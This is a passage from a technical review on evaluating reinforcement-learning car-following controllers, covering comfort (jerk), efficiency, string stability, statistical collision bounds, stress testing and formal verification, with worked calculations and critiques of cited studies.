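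Braking from close to 15 m/s, the policy had to exceed the jerk limit in the emergency, because increasing its braking at even 2 m/s³ would have been too gradual to avoid a collision. If the policy reacted at once and increased its braking evenly to the reported peak of 5 m/s², it had about 1.75 s to do so, which gives a jerk of 2.9 m/s³. That is less than the 3.3 m/s³ estimated above for the ISO cap at this speed. A slower reaction would have required more jerk.

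Comfort also depends on the time gap. Hart and colleagues trained versions of their policy with gaps of 1, 1.5 and 2 s and ran them behind the same recorded leader from Naples. The versions with shorter gaps accelerated and braked more, although all had the same weight on jerk. The policy also accelerated less than the real drivers in that experiment. At least one of those drivers followed much more closely than the policy does by default, so the policy's larger gap may explain part of the difference. A fair comparison of comfort would use the same time gap for both.

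### When the reward makes jerk almost free

A jerk penalty in the reward may not teach the policy to avoid jerk if the penalty is small compared with the other rewards the policy can receive.

Zhu and colleagues added three terms with equal weights: one for time to collision, one for headway and a penalty of jerk²/3600. The divisor comes from the largest jerk possible in their simulation, a change from −3 to 3 m/s² in 0.1 s, or 60 m/s³. This scales the penalty neatly to between 0 and 1, but it makes every realistic jerk almost free. The table compares it with the reward of Hart and colleagues:

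| Points per time step | Zhu and colleagues | Hart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible reward for distance | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Penalty for a jerk of 2 m/s³ | 0.0011 | 0.004 |
| Penalty for a jerk of 20 m/s³ | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Largest possible jerk penalty | 1 | 12.1 |

The first reward penalises a headway of 1.1 s, when about 1.3 s is ideal, as much per step as a jerk of 10 m/s³. The reward of Hart and colleagues penalises following 0.2 s too closely at 12 m/s as much as a jerk of about 4 m/s³. Relative to the distance reward, their jerk penalty is nearly five times as strong as the first one's. At the supposed comfort limit it is still under 1 per cent of the distance reward, but it grows with the square of the jerk, so it does deter violent changes in acceleration.

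Zhu and colleagues report that their policy settled at about 0.64 points per step, close to the maximum of 0.65. But a typical jerk of 6 m/s³ lowers the reward by only 0.01 points, so a policy could come this close and still give an unpleasant ride. Theirs stayed within 5 m/s³, perhaps because following ordinary traffic at a steady headway requires little jerk. Training a second policy without the jerk term and comparing how smoothly the two drive could show whether the term contributed anything.

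Some comfort rewards ignore jerk. The one Ibork and colleagues use depends only on the size of the acceleration, so a car that switches between 1 and −1 m/s² at every step, with a jerk of 20 m/s³ if the steps are 0.1 s long, scores the same for comfort as one that accelerates steadily at 1 m/s².

### Limiting jerk instead of penalising it

Designers can also make uncomfortable actions impossible. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies that control both speed and steering. At every 0.1 s step, a program works out which accelerations and steering rates keep the car within set limits on lengthwise and sideways acceleration and jerk. The policy can choose only from these.

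Clipping the policy's choice to the nearest permitted value is the obvious way to do this, but it makes many of the choices produce the same acceleration. Suppose a policy can choose between seven accelerations from −3 to 3 m/s², at intervals of 1 m/s². If the car is driving at a steady speed and the jerk limit is 2 m/s³, the acceleration may change by at most 0.2 m/s² in one time step. Clipping then leaves only three distinct accelerations, −0.2, 0 and 0.2 m/s². The researchers' adaptive method instead spreads all seven choices evenly between −0.2 and 0.2 m/s², and the middle one repeats the previous acceleration whenever the limits allow it. However, the same choice can then mean a different acceleration from one time step to the next, so the policy also receives the current limits as an input.

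The researchers trained the policies on 80,000 recorded traffic scenes and tested them on 10,000 others, each lasting about nine seconds. They tried "aggressive" limits, which correspond to the extremes of human driving, and "normal" limits, which correspond to what seated passengers tolerate.

| Version | Reached its goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 98.74% | 0.48% |
| Aggressive limits, clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% |
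| Aggressive limits, adaptive | 96.89% | 1.65% |
| Normal limits, clipped | 92.51% | 2.12% |
| Normal limits, adaptive | 92.73% | 2.27% |

Without enforced limits, the cars exceeded even the aggressive limits in more than a quarter of all steps, and the worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. With the adaptive method, they broke the limits in fewer than 0.01 per cent of steps. Rothenhäusler and colleagues conclude that enforcing comfort "costs little", which is reasonable for reaching the goal but not for safety, since collisions more than tripled under the aggressive limits and rose almost fivefold under the normal ones. The adaptive method's advantage over clipping is small compared with these increases, and clipping had fewer collisions under the normal limits.

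The researchers argue that the collision rate without limits is misleadingly low because those cars escaped through manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. That is a fair criticism of a simulator that allows absurd jerks, but a passenger would accept a very hard stop to avoid a crash, and a comfort limit forbids some stops that real brakes could manage. The study also includes steering, so it does not show how many of the extra collisions came from weaker braking. Collisions also rose in car following alone, where adding jerk limits to Liu and colleagues' policy increased them fivefold on German motorway data.

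In the full-braking example, a fixed limit can cause a crash. Suppose a follower at 15 m/s, 24.5 m behind its leader, reacts at once but can never exceed the motorway caps of 3.5 m/s² on deceleration and 2.5 m/s³ on jerk. It needs 42.4 m to stop but has only 37 m, so it hits the leader at 6.1 m/s (22 km/h). Training cannot prevent this. If harsh braking is penalised instead of capped, the policy can still brake harder when the danger justifies it. Under the reward of Hart and colleagues, building up to 5 m/s² of braking over one second incurs a total penalty of 0.25 points, while a nearly hopeless situation can incur a larger penalty in a single step.

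Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits weaken a car's defensive reactions, and suggest looser limits where more margin is needed. They do not describe a way to lift the limits in an emergency. A designer could lift them when the required deceleration passes a threshold, or leave emergencies to a separate braking system. Either way, the tester has to include the switch to emergency braking in the full-braking scenarios, because a late switch uses up the distance the car needs to stop. If the learned policy does the hard braking itself, it also needs training without the limits so that its training includes emergency stops.

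Limits alone do not produce a gentle ride either. Under the aggressive limits, the adaptive policy's longitudinal acceleration was between the normal and aggressive limits for about 74 per cent of its driving. Its reward covered only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, so training did not encourage smoother driving than the limits required. The researchers recommend combining hard limits, which rule out extremes, with a reward for smoothness within them.

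## Testing efficiency: desired speed, time gap and traffic flow

A policy could do well on safety and comfort by driving slowly, far behind its leader. Efficiency tests detect this, first with a single car on an empty road, then with a leader, and finally with a line of vehicles.

### Reaching and holding the desired speed

The basic test starts the car from rest on an empty road and records its speed for a minute or two. Control engineers summarise such a run with a few standard numbers. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) defines rise time as the time taken to reach 90 per cent of the target, and overshoot as the largest excess over the target, as a percentage of the target. Steady-state error is the remaining difference from the target after the speed settles, averaged over the end of the run.

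With the policy's maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², the car needs 6.75 s from standstill to reach 13.5 m/s, 90 per cent of its desired speed. If it builds up and releases the acceleration at a comfortable 2 m/s³, it reaches the full 15 m/s after 8.5 s. Rise time alone can mislead, because some definitions don't refer to the desired speed. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) defines it as the time taken to reach the value at which the system settles, so a car that settles at 12 m/s can have a short rise time without ever reaching 15 m/s.

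The free-driving reward of Hart and colleagues drops to zero just above 15 m/s, so the policy could well settle at too low a speed. Driving 0.1 m/s too fast reduces the reward by a whole point per time step, 150 times the 0.007 points lost by driving 0.1 m/s too slowly.

A perfect policy would still settle at exactly 15 m/s. A trained network is only approximately right, so it may stop accelerating at 14.9 or 15.1 m/s, and the reward penalizes the second error far more. The critic adds to the effect because a small network tends to smooth a sudden drop into a slope, which can put the highest estimated value somewhat below 15 m/s. Fluctuations in speed lower the best target further. If the speed has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, the average speed reward is highest when the car aims 0.29 m/s below its desired speed, and this gap grows to 0.73 m/s when the standard deviation is 0.3 m/s.

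Smooth rewards can cause errors too. In *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) used the same training algorithm as Hart and colleagues to keep a set time gap behind a leader at constant speed. When the reward penalised the square of the gap error, the policy settled 0.27 m from its target. When it penalised the absolute error, the policy settled within 0.003 m, but the jerk had sharp peaks.

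A numerical optimiser using the same squared reward left practically no error, so the formula itself did not cause the problem. The error arose because a squared penalty is nearly flat close to the target. An error of 0.27 m lowers the reward by about 0.0001 points per step, which a critic can easily fail to detect. The absolute penalty lowers it by 0.006 points. Wang and colleagues kept the square and added a penalty on accumulated error that counts mainly late in the run. This reduced the error to between 0.007 and 0.009 m without the large peaks.

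Hills are another source of error. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a vehicle that settles below its target speed on a slope because its controller responds only to the present error. Hart and colleagues' policy also has no memory of past errors, and their simulation has no hills. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) calls steady-state error an open problem in reinforcement-learning control, and adds to a policy's output a term that accumulates over time.

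The scripted run by Hart and colleagues has two free-driving phases, one before the approach to the standing car and one after the leader speeds away. The follower reaches 15 m/s in the first and keeps to it in the second, but Hart and colleagues don't report the remaining speed error. The first phase also includes only about five seconds at constant speed if the car starts from rest, because the car accelerates for the first 56 m and starts braking at 130 m.

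Neither phase starts above the desired speed, as happens when a car enters a lower speed limit. Training didn't cover this case either, because every free-driving episode began between 0 and 15 m/s. The reward may encourage harsh braking here, because a car that starts at 20 m/s gets no speed reward until it slows to 15 m/s. Slowing at a comfortable 2 m/s² loses about 16 points of discounted reward, while building up to full braking within half a second loses only about 10, including the jerk penalties. A policy that had learned this difference would brake violently even on an empty road, so the test should include a start at 20 m/s.

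### Keeping the intended time gap

To test following, the tester has the leader hold a constant speed until the gap settles, and repeats this at several speeds. The measured time gap should match the policy's setting. At low speed, the error is better reported in metres, because an error of 1 m changes the time gap by 0.07 s at 15 m/s but by 1 s at 1 m/s, and the time gap is undefined at standstill.

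Leader speeds just below the desired speed also need care. If the free-driving network settles at 14.7 m/s, a leader at 14.8 m/s pulls away by 6 m every minute, and the time gap grows without limit however well the car-following network works.

Hart and colleagues trained a separate network for each of three time gaps: 1, 1.5 and 2 s. Each network approximately kept its time gap behind the recorded Naples leader whenever the car was moving. This is a good result because the leader's speed varies, though they show it only as a graph. Since each time gap has its own network, a car that offers its driver three time gaps needs three sets of tests.

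### From time gap to traffic flow

The time gap largely determines how many vehicles a lane can carry. At a steady speed v, each vehicle takes up its own length L, the standstill gap and the distance vT, so the flow in vehicles per hour is

$$q = \frac{3600\,v}{vT+g_{\min}+L}$$

For 5 m vehicles at 15 m/s with a standstill gap of 2 m, the three versions give the flows below. The last column shows the trade-off in safety as the constant braking a follower needs to stop 2 m short of a leader that brakes at 9 m/s², if the follower reacts after one second.

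| Time gap | Gap | Flow (vehicles per hour) | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 17 m | 2,455 | 9.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 24.5 m | 1,831 | 5.6 m/s² |
| 2.0 s | 32 m | 1,459 | 4.1 m/s² |

Shortening the time gap from 1.5 to 1 s raises the flow by a third, but the follower then needs all the braking its tyres can provide. Rules on following distance also limit the flow. UN Regulation 157 requires a gap of at least about 23 m at this speed, which allows at most about 1,930 vehicles per hour.

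The formula describes identical vehicles at constant speed. On a real road, flow also depends on how quickly vehicles close up again after slowing. Hart and colleagues name the maximum flow through a bottleneck and the outflow from a jam as important measures, but leave both to a later paper.

Kumar, Chakraborty and Peruru (2026), in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow*, measured the flow of a learned policy in changing traffic, but without a bottleneck. They trained it behind 938 recorded leaders from the I-80 highway, using TD3, a more stable successor to the algorithm Hart and colleagues used. The policy receives the desired time gap as an input, so one network covers all time-gap settings. They simulated 100 vehicles in a line behind an artificial leader with speeds from zero to 90 km/h, and calculated flow and density from the trajectories. Vehicles controlled by the IDM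 represented human drivers.

| Share of learned vehicles | Highest flow (vehicles per hour) | Density at that flow (vehicles per km) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,596 | 45 |
| 25% | 1,609 | 45 |
| 50% | 1,614 | 46 |
| 75% | 1,632 | 47 |
| 100% | 1,716 | 50 |

All vehicles had a time gap setting of 1.5 s. The reported figures suggest that the learned vehicles increased flow by following more closely, a simpler explanation for the total gain of 7.52 per cent than the one Kumar and colleagues give, which is smoother driving with less unnecessary acceleration. Dividing flow by density gives a speed of about 35 km/h in both the first row (IDM) and the last (policy), but each vehicle takes up 22.2 m of road in the first and 20 m in the last. For 5 m vehicles with a standstill gap of 2 m, that means time gaps of 1.54 s for the IDM and 1.36 s for the policy, apparently shorter than the policy's setting.

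The gain is also small compared with other variation in the results. With learned vehicles only, the highest flow was, as expected, greater when 60 per cent had a time gap of 1 s (1,773 vehicles per hour) than when 60 per cent had 2 s (1,508), with the rest split equally between the other two settings in each case. But two other mixtures, both with an average of about 1.5 s, reached 1,683 and 1,632, compared with 1,716 when every vehicle had 1.5 s. Flow can therefore differ by 5 per cent with no change in the average time gap. Some of this difference may be chance, since Kumar and colleagues used a single leader trajectory, which they list as a limitation.

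They conclude that the higher flow does not compromise safety. I would limit that claim to ordinary traffic, because their policy cannot brake harder than 4 m/s².

A follower travelling at 15 m/s with a time gap of 1 s has 29.5 m in which to stop if its leader brakes at 9 m/s². The follower needs 28.1 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², so it avoids a collision only if it reacts within a tenth of a second.

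### Disturbances in a line of vehicles

Steady flow also requires that small disturbances die out. If a leader slows by 1 m/s and each follower slows slightly more than the vehicle ahead, vehicles far enough back come to a halt. A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes back. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025) distinguishes this from local stability, the weaker requirement that a single follower return to steady driving after a disturbance.

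The exact condition uses the gain. Suppose the leader's speed swings gently around a constant value with angular frequency ω. A follower with a linear controller swings at the same frequency, and the gain |G(iω)| is the size of its swing divided by the leader's. A line of such vehicles is string stable if

$$|G(i\omega)| \le 1 \quad \text{for every } \omega$$

A simple controller shows what this demands. Let the follower's acceleration be k(g − g_min − vT) + k_v(v_l − v), so that it corrects errors in the gap with strength k and differences in speed with strength k_v. The gain is then

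$$|G(i\omega)|^2 = \frac{k^2+k_v^2\omega^2}{(k-\omega^2)^2+(k_v+kT)^2\omega^2}$$

and it stays at or below 1 at every frequency if

$$kT^2+2k_vT \ge 2$$

With k = 0.2 and k_v = 0.5, the left side is 2.8 for a time gap of 2 s, 1.95 for 1.5 s and 1.2 for 1 s. Only the 2 s gap meets the condition. At 1 s, the gain peaks at 1.06 for swings with a period of about 24 s. Each vehicle enlarges such a swing by 6 per cent, so after ten vehicles it is 79 per cent larger. A shorter time gap therefore raises the steady flow but makes that flow harder to maintain.

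A stronger response to speed differences helps meet the condition, which holds for any positive k if k_v equals 1/T. *A Nonlinear CTH-Based Adaptive Cruise Controller With Safety and String Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves a matching result for a nonlinear cruise controller. Such a proof needs an explicit formula simple enough to analyze, which a network of 1,200 parameters does not readily provide.

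### The five-follower tests

Studies of learned policies therefore often use a simpler test. They simulate several followers in a line and check whether the variance of acceleration falls from each vehicle to the next. Hart and colleagues ran five copies of their policy, first behind a leader generated by the random process used in training and then behind a recorded leader from Naples. In both runs the variance fell along the line, and with the random leader the last follower had the lowest variance. When the Naples leader stopped, all five followers stopped with the intended minimum gap. Lines that mixed the policy's three time-gap versions, in any order, also reduced acceleration and jerk.

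The Naples run is better evidence than the run with the random leader, whose speed is so jumpy that its acceleration variance exceeds 100 m²/s⁴. The policy's acceleration limits keep any follower's variance below about 30 m²/s⁴, so a drop from the random leader to the first follower was inevitable. In that run, only the comparisons among the followers are evidence about the policy.

Hart and colleagues call their policy "unconditionally string stable", and *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning* reports string stability for its successor, even when the leader brakes fully. A handful of runs can't establish string stability. The variance combines contributions from all frequencies, so strong damping of fast oscillations can hide the growth of slow ones.

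The simple controller with a time gap of 1 s, which is string unstable, illustrates the problem. Suppose the leader's speed combines a slow swing of 1 m/s every 24 s with a fast swing of 0.5 m/s every 4 s. By the fifth follower, the fast swing has almost vanished and the variance of acceleration is 83 per cent below the leader's, but the slow swing has grown by a third. Comparing neighbouring vehicles would reveal the growth in this case, because the variance rises again from the third follower onwards. With more fast movement in the leader's speed, the rise would begin further back. Growth is also easy to miss in a short line of vehicles. At 1 per cent per vehicle, a disturbance grows by 5 per cent after five vehicles but nearly triples after a hundred.

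The size of the leader's speed swings also matters, because a neural network's response is not linear. *Traffic Wave Properties for Automated Vehicles During Traffic Oscillations via Analytical Approximations* (2024) calculates that the gain of an otherwise unstable controller falls once the swings are large enough to reach the vehicle's limits. Tests with only large swings may therefore show damping even though small disturbances still grow. *Nonlinear Oscillatory Response of Automated Vehicle Car-following* (2025) discusses cases in which such limits make the usual linear analysis misleading.

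A more thorough test varies the leader's speed at one frequency at a time and measures the gain directly. According to the 2025 study, frequencies up to 0.5 Hz are sufficient, based on recorded traffic. Testing ten frequencies at five average speeds and three swing sizes would take 150 short simulations, each with a single follower. These would still cover only a sample of conditions, but they would include the slow swings that a five-vehicle run can hide.

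Another option is to approximate the network by a linear controller around each steady speed and check the gain condition there. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) does this for a learned model and finds it string unstable at every steady state, while a version trained with an added stability term meets the condition at all of them. The check covers only small disturbances, but it shows that a network trained for other goals isn't necessarily string stable.

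### Building string stability into the controller

*An integrated deep reinforcement learning-linear control strategy for longitudinal control* (Yi, Xu and Wang, 2026, Transportation Research Part C) uses a neural network to set three gains for a linear controller at each time step, rather than to set the acceleration directly. The controller responds to the gap error, the speed difference and the leader's acceleration, which it receives with a 0.2 s delay. A program then checks whether the gains meet a string-stability condition and, if they don't, searches for nearby values that do.

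Adding a third term for the leader's acceleration makes the condition easier to meet. If the vehicle responds instantly and this term has strength k_a, the main inequality becomes kT² + 2k_vT + 2k_a ≥ 2. The simple controller that failed at a time gap of 1 s would meet it with k_a = 0.5.

Yi and colleagues tested five kinds of follower on 386 recorded leaders from I-80. Their damping ratio is the square root of the follower's summed squared accelerations, divided by the same quantity for the leader, so a value below 1 means the follower accelerated less overall than the leader.

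| Follower | Average damping ratio | Events with a ratio below 1 | Average time headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned strengths with check | 0.71 | 98% | 1.41 s |
| Learned acceleration, TD3 | 0.88 | 79% | 1.39 s |
| Learned acceleration, DDPG | 0.94 | 87% | 1.39 s |
| Linear controller, fixed strengths | 1.01 | 7% | 1.44 s |
| Recorded human drivers | 1.04 | 48% | 1.65 s |

The combined controller damped disturbances best, while keeping almost the same headway as the two purely learned policies. However, the ratios below 1 may somewhat overstate the damping. Kumar and colleagues point out that accelerations derived from these recordings contain measurement noise, and noise in the leader's acceleration lowers the ratio of a simulated follower that drives smoothly.

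The table also shows that single runs are unreliable. The combined controller met the stability condition at every moment, yet in 2 per cent of events its ratio was above 1, mainly because it started with a large gap and accelerated to close it. The fixed controller never met the condition, but its ratio was still below 1 in 7 per cent of events.

In a line of ten vehicles, the ratio rose from 0.45 for the first follower to 0.86 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten ratios shows that the last vehicle's typical acceleration was under 3 per cent of the leader's. In a line of 100, the ratio levelled off between 0.978 and 0.989, as expected of a stable line. The first vehicles remove the fast swings, and the slow ones that remain have a gain close to 1 because every follower must eventually match a lasting change of speed.

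Yi and colleagues say that their method guarantees string stability in theory, but the condition they use applies to a controller with constant strengths, and the strengths in their controller can change at every step. A system that switches between controllers can be unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, so meeting the condition at every step does not prove that the whole line of vehicles is stable. The check is still a sensible safeguard, and the 100-vehicle simulation supports it.

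In *Bilateral Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Better-than-human Car-following*, Shi, Ai and colleagues (2022) took a different approach and gave the policy information about the vehicle behind. The policy observes the gap and speed difference to the vehicles ahead and behind, and its reward also counts the safety and headway of the vehicle behind. They trained it on a simulated loop road with ten vehicles, five of which it controlled. They then placed ten copies in a line at 20 m/s, behind a leader whose speed oscillated.

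| Follower | Target headway | Actual headway | Average jerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, sees both neighbours | 1.26 s | 1.18 s | 0.057 m/s³ |
| Learned, sees only the leader | 1.26 s | 1.34 s | 0.352 m/s³ |
| Learned, sees both neighbours | 0.8 s | 0.83 s | 0.345 m/s³ |
| Learned, sees only the leader | 0.8 s | 0.99 s | 0.278 m/s³ |

At the longer headway, the backward-looking policy had a sixth of the jerk of the forward-looking policy and kept the line of vehicles more compact. At the shorter headway, it stayed closer to its target but had more jerk. Shi and colleagues judged string stability from plots of the vehicles' positions and reported no gain or damping ratio, so their claim that the policy damps disturbances best is hard to compare with other studies.

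The short headway would also be dangerous in an emergency. The headway includes the leader's length, so 0.83 s at 20 m/s leaves a gap of 11.6 m between 5 m vehicles. The policy can brake at no more than 3 m/s². If the leader brakes at 9 m/s², the follower hits it after two seconds at a closing speed of 11.8 m/s (42 km/h), even if the follower reacts at once.

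## How far tests and proofs can rule out a collision

A policy can pass every test described so far and still collide in a situation that none of them covered. Statistics can put an upper bound on how often this happens, if the test runs are a fair sample of the driving in question. A mathematical proof can rule out collisions completely, but only in a model of the two cars, which may leave out something important.

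### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a policy collides with probability p in each run. The chance of no collision in n independent runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For the 15 collision-free runs of Hart and colleagues' policy behind the Naples leaders, the bound on the collision rate is 18 per cent. A policy that hits one leader in ten would pass this test about one time in five. It would take about 30,000 collision-free runs to support a collision rate below 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 runs if one of them ends in a collision.

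The formula requires independent runs. A trained policy usually contains no randomness, so repeating one scenario 30,000 times counts as a single run. Cutting a long recording into a hundred pieces gives fewer than a hundred independent runs, because the same driver appears in all of them. If several of the Naples leaders drove in the same line of cars, their speeds would be very similar, and the true bound would be higher than 18 per cent.

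The runs must also be drawn at random from the driving that the claim is about. A grid of 450 emergency stops is not a random sample, so a collision-free result applies only to those 450 combinations and gives no collision rate for the road. A bound from unrepresentative runs can be far too low. The jerk-limited policy of Liu and colleagues had no collisions in roughly 400 US test episodes, which gives an upper bound of 0.74 per cent, but its actual collision rate on the German data was three times that.

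Retraining the policy resets the count to zero. Fixing a fault that the test revealed also resets it, because the new version was chosen to pass those runs.

The same arithmetic applies to distance driven on real roads. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) puts the US average at one police-reported crash per 530,000 miles and one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show that a car crashes no more often than this, testers must drive it three times as far without such a crash, which is 1.6 million miles for police-reported crashes and 300 million for fatal ones.

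### Making dangerous leaders more common

Most of those miles are uneventful, so Zhao and colleagues save time by simulating lead vehicles that behave dangerously far more often than real ones. They then correct the result for this exaggeration, a method called importance sampling.

Suppose a leader brakes hard in 1 of 10,000 real car-following events. A tester simulates 100 events, makes the leader brake hard in 50 of them, and sees 10 crashes, all after hard braking. Hard braking was 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each crash counts as only 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimated crash rate is 10/100 × 1/5,000, or 1 in 50,000. In general, the estimate from n runs is

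$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{f^*(x_i)}$$

where I is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, f(x) is the probability density of the leader's movements x in real traffic, and f*(x) is their density in the exaggerated test.

Zhao and colleagues estimated f from 163,332 car-following events recorded in Michigan. In their model, the leader's acceleration changes every 0.3 s to about 0.85 times its previous value plus a random term with a standard deviation of 0.39 m/s². For f*, they calculated the most probable sequence of random terms that makes the follower hit the leader at a given moment, and shifted the mean of the random terms towards that sequence. They chose the moment of the crash at random so that it varied between tests.

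The follower was a conventional cruise controller with a time gap of 2 s. Estimating its crash rate to within 20 per cent, at 80 per cent confidence, took 3,840 exaggerated runs. The same precision required 430 million ordinary random runs, which implies a crash rate of roughly one in ten million events. The two estimates agreed. For conflicts, defined as a gap below 9 m, exaggeration cut the number of runs by a smaller factor, about 300, because conflicts are less rare than crashes.

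When Zhao and colleagues made the leader erratic in no particular direction, by drawing the random terms from a wider range, a million runs gave no usable crash rate. Violent movements that cancel out a moment later seldom cause a crash, so the jittery leader that Hart and colleagues used in training has the same weakness.

The exaggerated runs revealed a dangerous pattern that was reportedly missing from the standard tests of the time. The leader speeds up, the follower accelerates to catch up, and then the leader brakes hard. The follower needs more distance to stop than if it had been holding a steady speed. Suppose it is driving at 15 m/s, 24.5 m behind a leader that brakes at 9 m/s² from the same speed, and it changes its acceleration at 5 m/s³ until it is braking at 5 m/s². If it was holding its speed, it needs 29.8 m to stop. If it was accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs 37.3 m and hits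 the leader, whose rear bumper stops 37 m from the follower's starting point.

The estimated crash rate depends on the leader model, which is weakest in emergencies. For the modelled leader to go from steady driving to braking at 6 m/s², the random term would have to be three standard deviations below its mean for about nine steps in a row, or 2.7 s. The reference driver in UN Regulation 157 reaches harder braking in 0.6 s. The researchers also averaged the recorded accelerations over 1.6 s, which softens any sudden stop in the data. Their estimated rate therefore largely leaves out abrupt full braking.

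The method would be harder to apply to a neural network. Zhao and colleagues could calculate the most probable crash efficiently because linear equations describe their follower. For a learned policy, the tester has to search for dangerous sequences by trial. The reweighting remains valid, but if the search misses one type of crash, the exaggerated leader will rarely produce it, and the estimate will usually be too low.

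### Searching for a crash

To find faults rather than estimate a crash rate, the tester can drop the reweighting and use falsification, in which a program searches for any leader trajectory that causes a crash. The program tries a trajectory, measures how close the cars come, and changes the trajectory to bring them closer. A variant called adaptive stress testing also scores how probable each of the leader's movements is, so the search tends towards the most likely crash it can find.

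In *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019), the leader is trained to make the car behind hit it. The car behind used adaptive cruise control in CARLA, a driving simulator. Training produced different leader policies that caused a collision. A trained leader responds to the follower's actions, so a tester can reuse it from new starting positions, whereas a fixed trajectory may work from only one.

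The search needs limits on the leader's acceleration and the starting gap. As with the cut-in grid, the tester also has to exclude crashes that no follower could avoid.

Zhao and colleagues point out that a worst case without a probability gives no information about risk on the road, but an avoidable crash is still a fault worth fixing, and it makes a good permanent test for later versions. A search that finds no such crash is harder to interpret. The runs are not random draws, so the 3/n rule does not apply, and a different search might find one.

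### Bounding every state the cars can reach

Verification covers all starting states in a given range at once, including those between the points of a grid. Reachability analysis does this by calculating with ranges. If the gap is between 20 and 21 m and the closing speed is between 1 and 2 m/s, then 0.1 s later the gap must be between 19.8 and 20.9 m. The analysis also computes, layer by layer, the range of accelerations the network can output for these inputs, and uses it to update the range of speeds. It repeats this for every time step. If the resulting ranges never include an unsafe state, no starting state in the original range can lead to one.

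The ranges include combinations of gap and closing speed that cannot occur, such as 19.8 m with 1 m/s in the example. These errors accumulate, so after many steps the ranges may include a collision even if the real car would never have one, and the result is then inconclusive. Better tools track which gaps can occur with which speeds, or split the starting range into smaller pieces.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest results on a cruise-control problem from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for verification tools. The controller is a neural network with five layers of 20 neurons, built to reproduce a conventional optimising controller. It outputs a command every 0.1 s. The follower starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, 79 to 100 m behind a leader driving at 32 to 32.2 m/s. The leader then receives a command to brake at 2 m/s². For the next 5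 s, the distance must stay above 10 m plus 1.4 s times the follower's speed, or about 52 m at the start. All four tools proved this, in 0.12 to 3.2 s of computing time. The fastest simplified the problem by letting the network act continuously.

The requirement is very easy to meet. With the half-second lag in its brakes, the leader slows to about 23 m/s and covers 139.5 m in the 5 s. A follower that ignores the leader and holds 30.2 m/s covers 151 m. Even from the least favourable start, the cars end up 67 m apart, 15 m more than required. A car with no controller would therefore pass, and would hit the leader about five seconds after the period the proof covers. The benchmark is useful for comparing tools, but the proof does not show that the controller can handle an emergency.

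A safety proof also applies only to the vehicle model it assumes. *NNV* (2020), which describes an earlier verification tool, reports that a similar network performed well with the simple vehicle model used in its training. With a small friction term added to the model, the gap fell below the safe distance in some cases.

Network size should not prevent a similar proof for the policy of Hart and colleagues, whose car-following network has only 64 hidden neurons. Run length is more of a problem, because a 50 s run contains 500 decisions, compared with 50 in the benchmark. Another ARCH-COMP problem, balancing a pole on a cart, also requires 500 decisions, and only one tool solved it, after shrinking each starting range to 40 per cent of its width. Sasaki and colleagues report that the tools can solve almost the same problems as in 2025. *Closing the Loop* (2026) tests a newer method on the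 2025 problems, including cruise control, but the method calculates the motion in discrete steps, so the results do not cover the moments between steps.

### Proofs without a time limit

A proof can cover a trip of any length if it shows that a safe state always leads to another safe state. This is easiest to see for a braking rule with no learning in it. Let the follower have the distance

$$D = g - g_{\min} + \frac{v_l^2}{2b_l}$$

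in which to stop, where b_l is the hardest the leader can brake. The rule is to brake at b = v²/(2D), the constant rate that uses exactly this distance.

In a short time dt, the follower moves forward by v dt, and its remaining stopping distance at rate b shrinks by the same amount. The leader moves forward by v_l dt, while its own stopping distance shrinks by at most v_l dt. The available distance D therefore shrinks by at most v dt, so it never falls below the follower's remaining stopping distance. The required braking cannot increase, so if the brakes can supply it at the start, they can supply it until the car stops.

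A complete model combines this rule with a formula for normal driving and switches to the rule when the required braking reaches a set value. Its designer can prove that a car that starts with enough room never collides and never brakes harder than a fixed limit.

A neural network will not follow a braking rule exactly, so a proof for a network has to allow a range of accelerations, called a control envelope. If the leader holds its speed, the follower can brake at up to B, and the next decision comes within T seconds, an acceleration a is safe when

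$$g - \Delta v\,T - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 \;\ge\; \frac{(\Delta v + aT)^2}{2B}$$

as long as the follower is still closing in after T seconds. The left side is the gap at the next decision, and the right side is the gap the follower will then need if it brakes fully. With B = 9 m/s², T = 0.1 s, a gap of 2.7 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s, the follower may coast for another step but may not accelerate at 2 m/s².

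Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use such an envelope to verify a neural network. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for programs that control physical motion, and a theorem prover checks the proofs. They prove that any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe forever, and separately check that the network's output is inside the envelope for every state from which a collision is still avoidable. This check covers a single decision, so errors cannot build up over time as they can in reachability analysis.

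In their cruise-control example, the leader drives at constant speed, so the proof does not apply if the leader brakes. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) covers the case where both cars may accelerate and brake within fixed limits, and the follower's reaction time and braking strength may vary during the trip.

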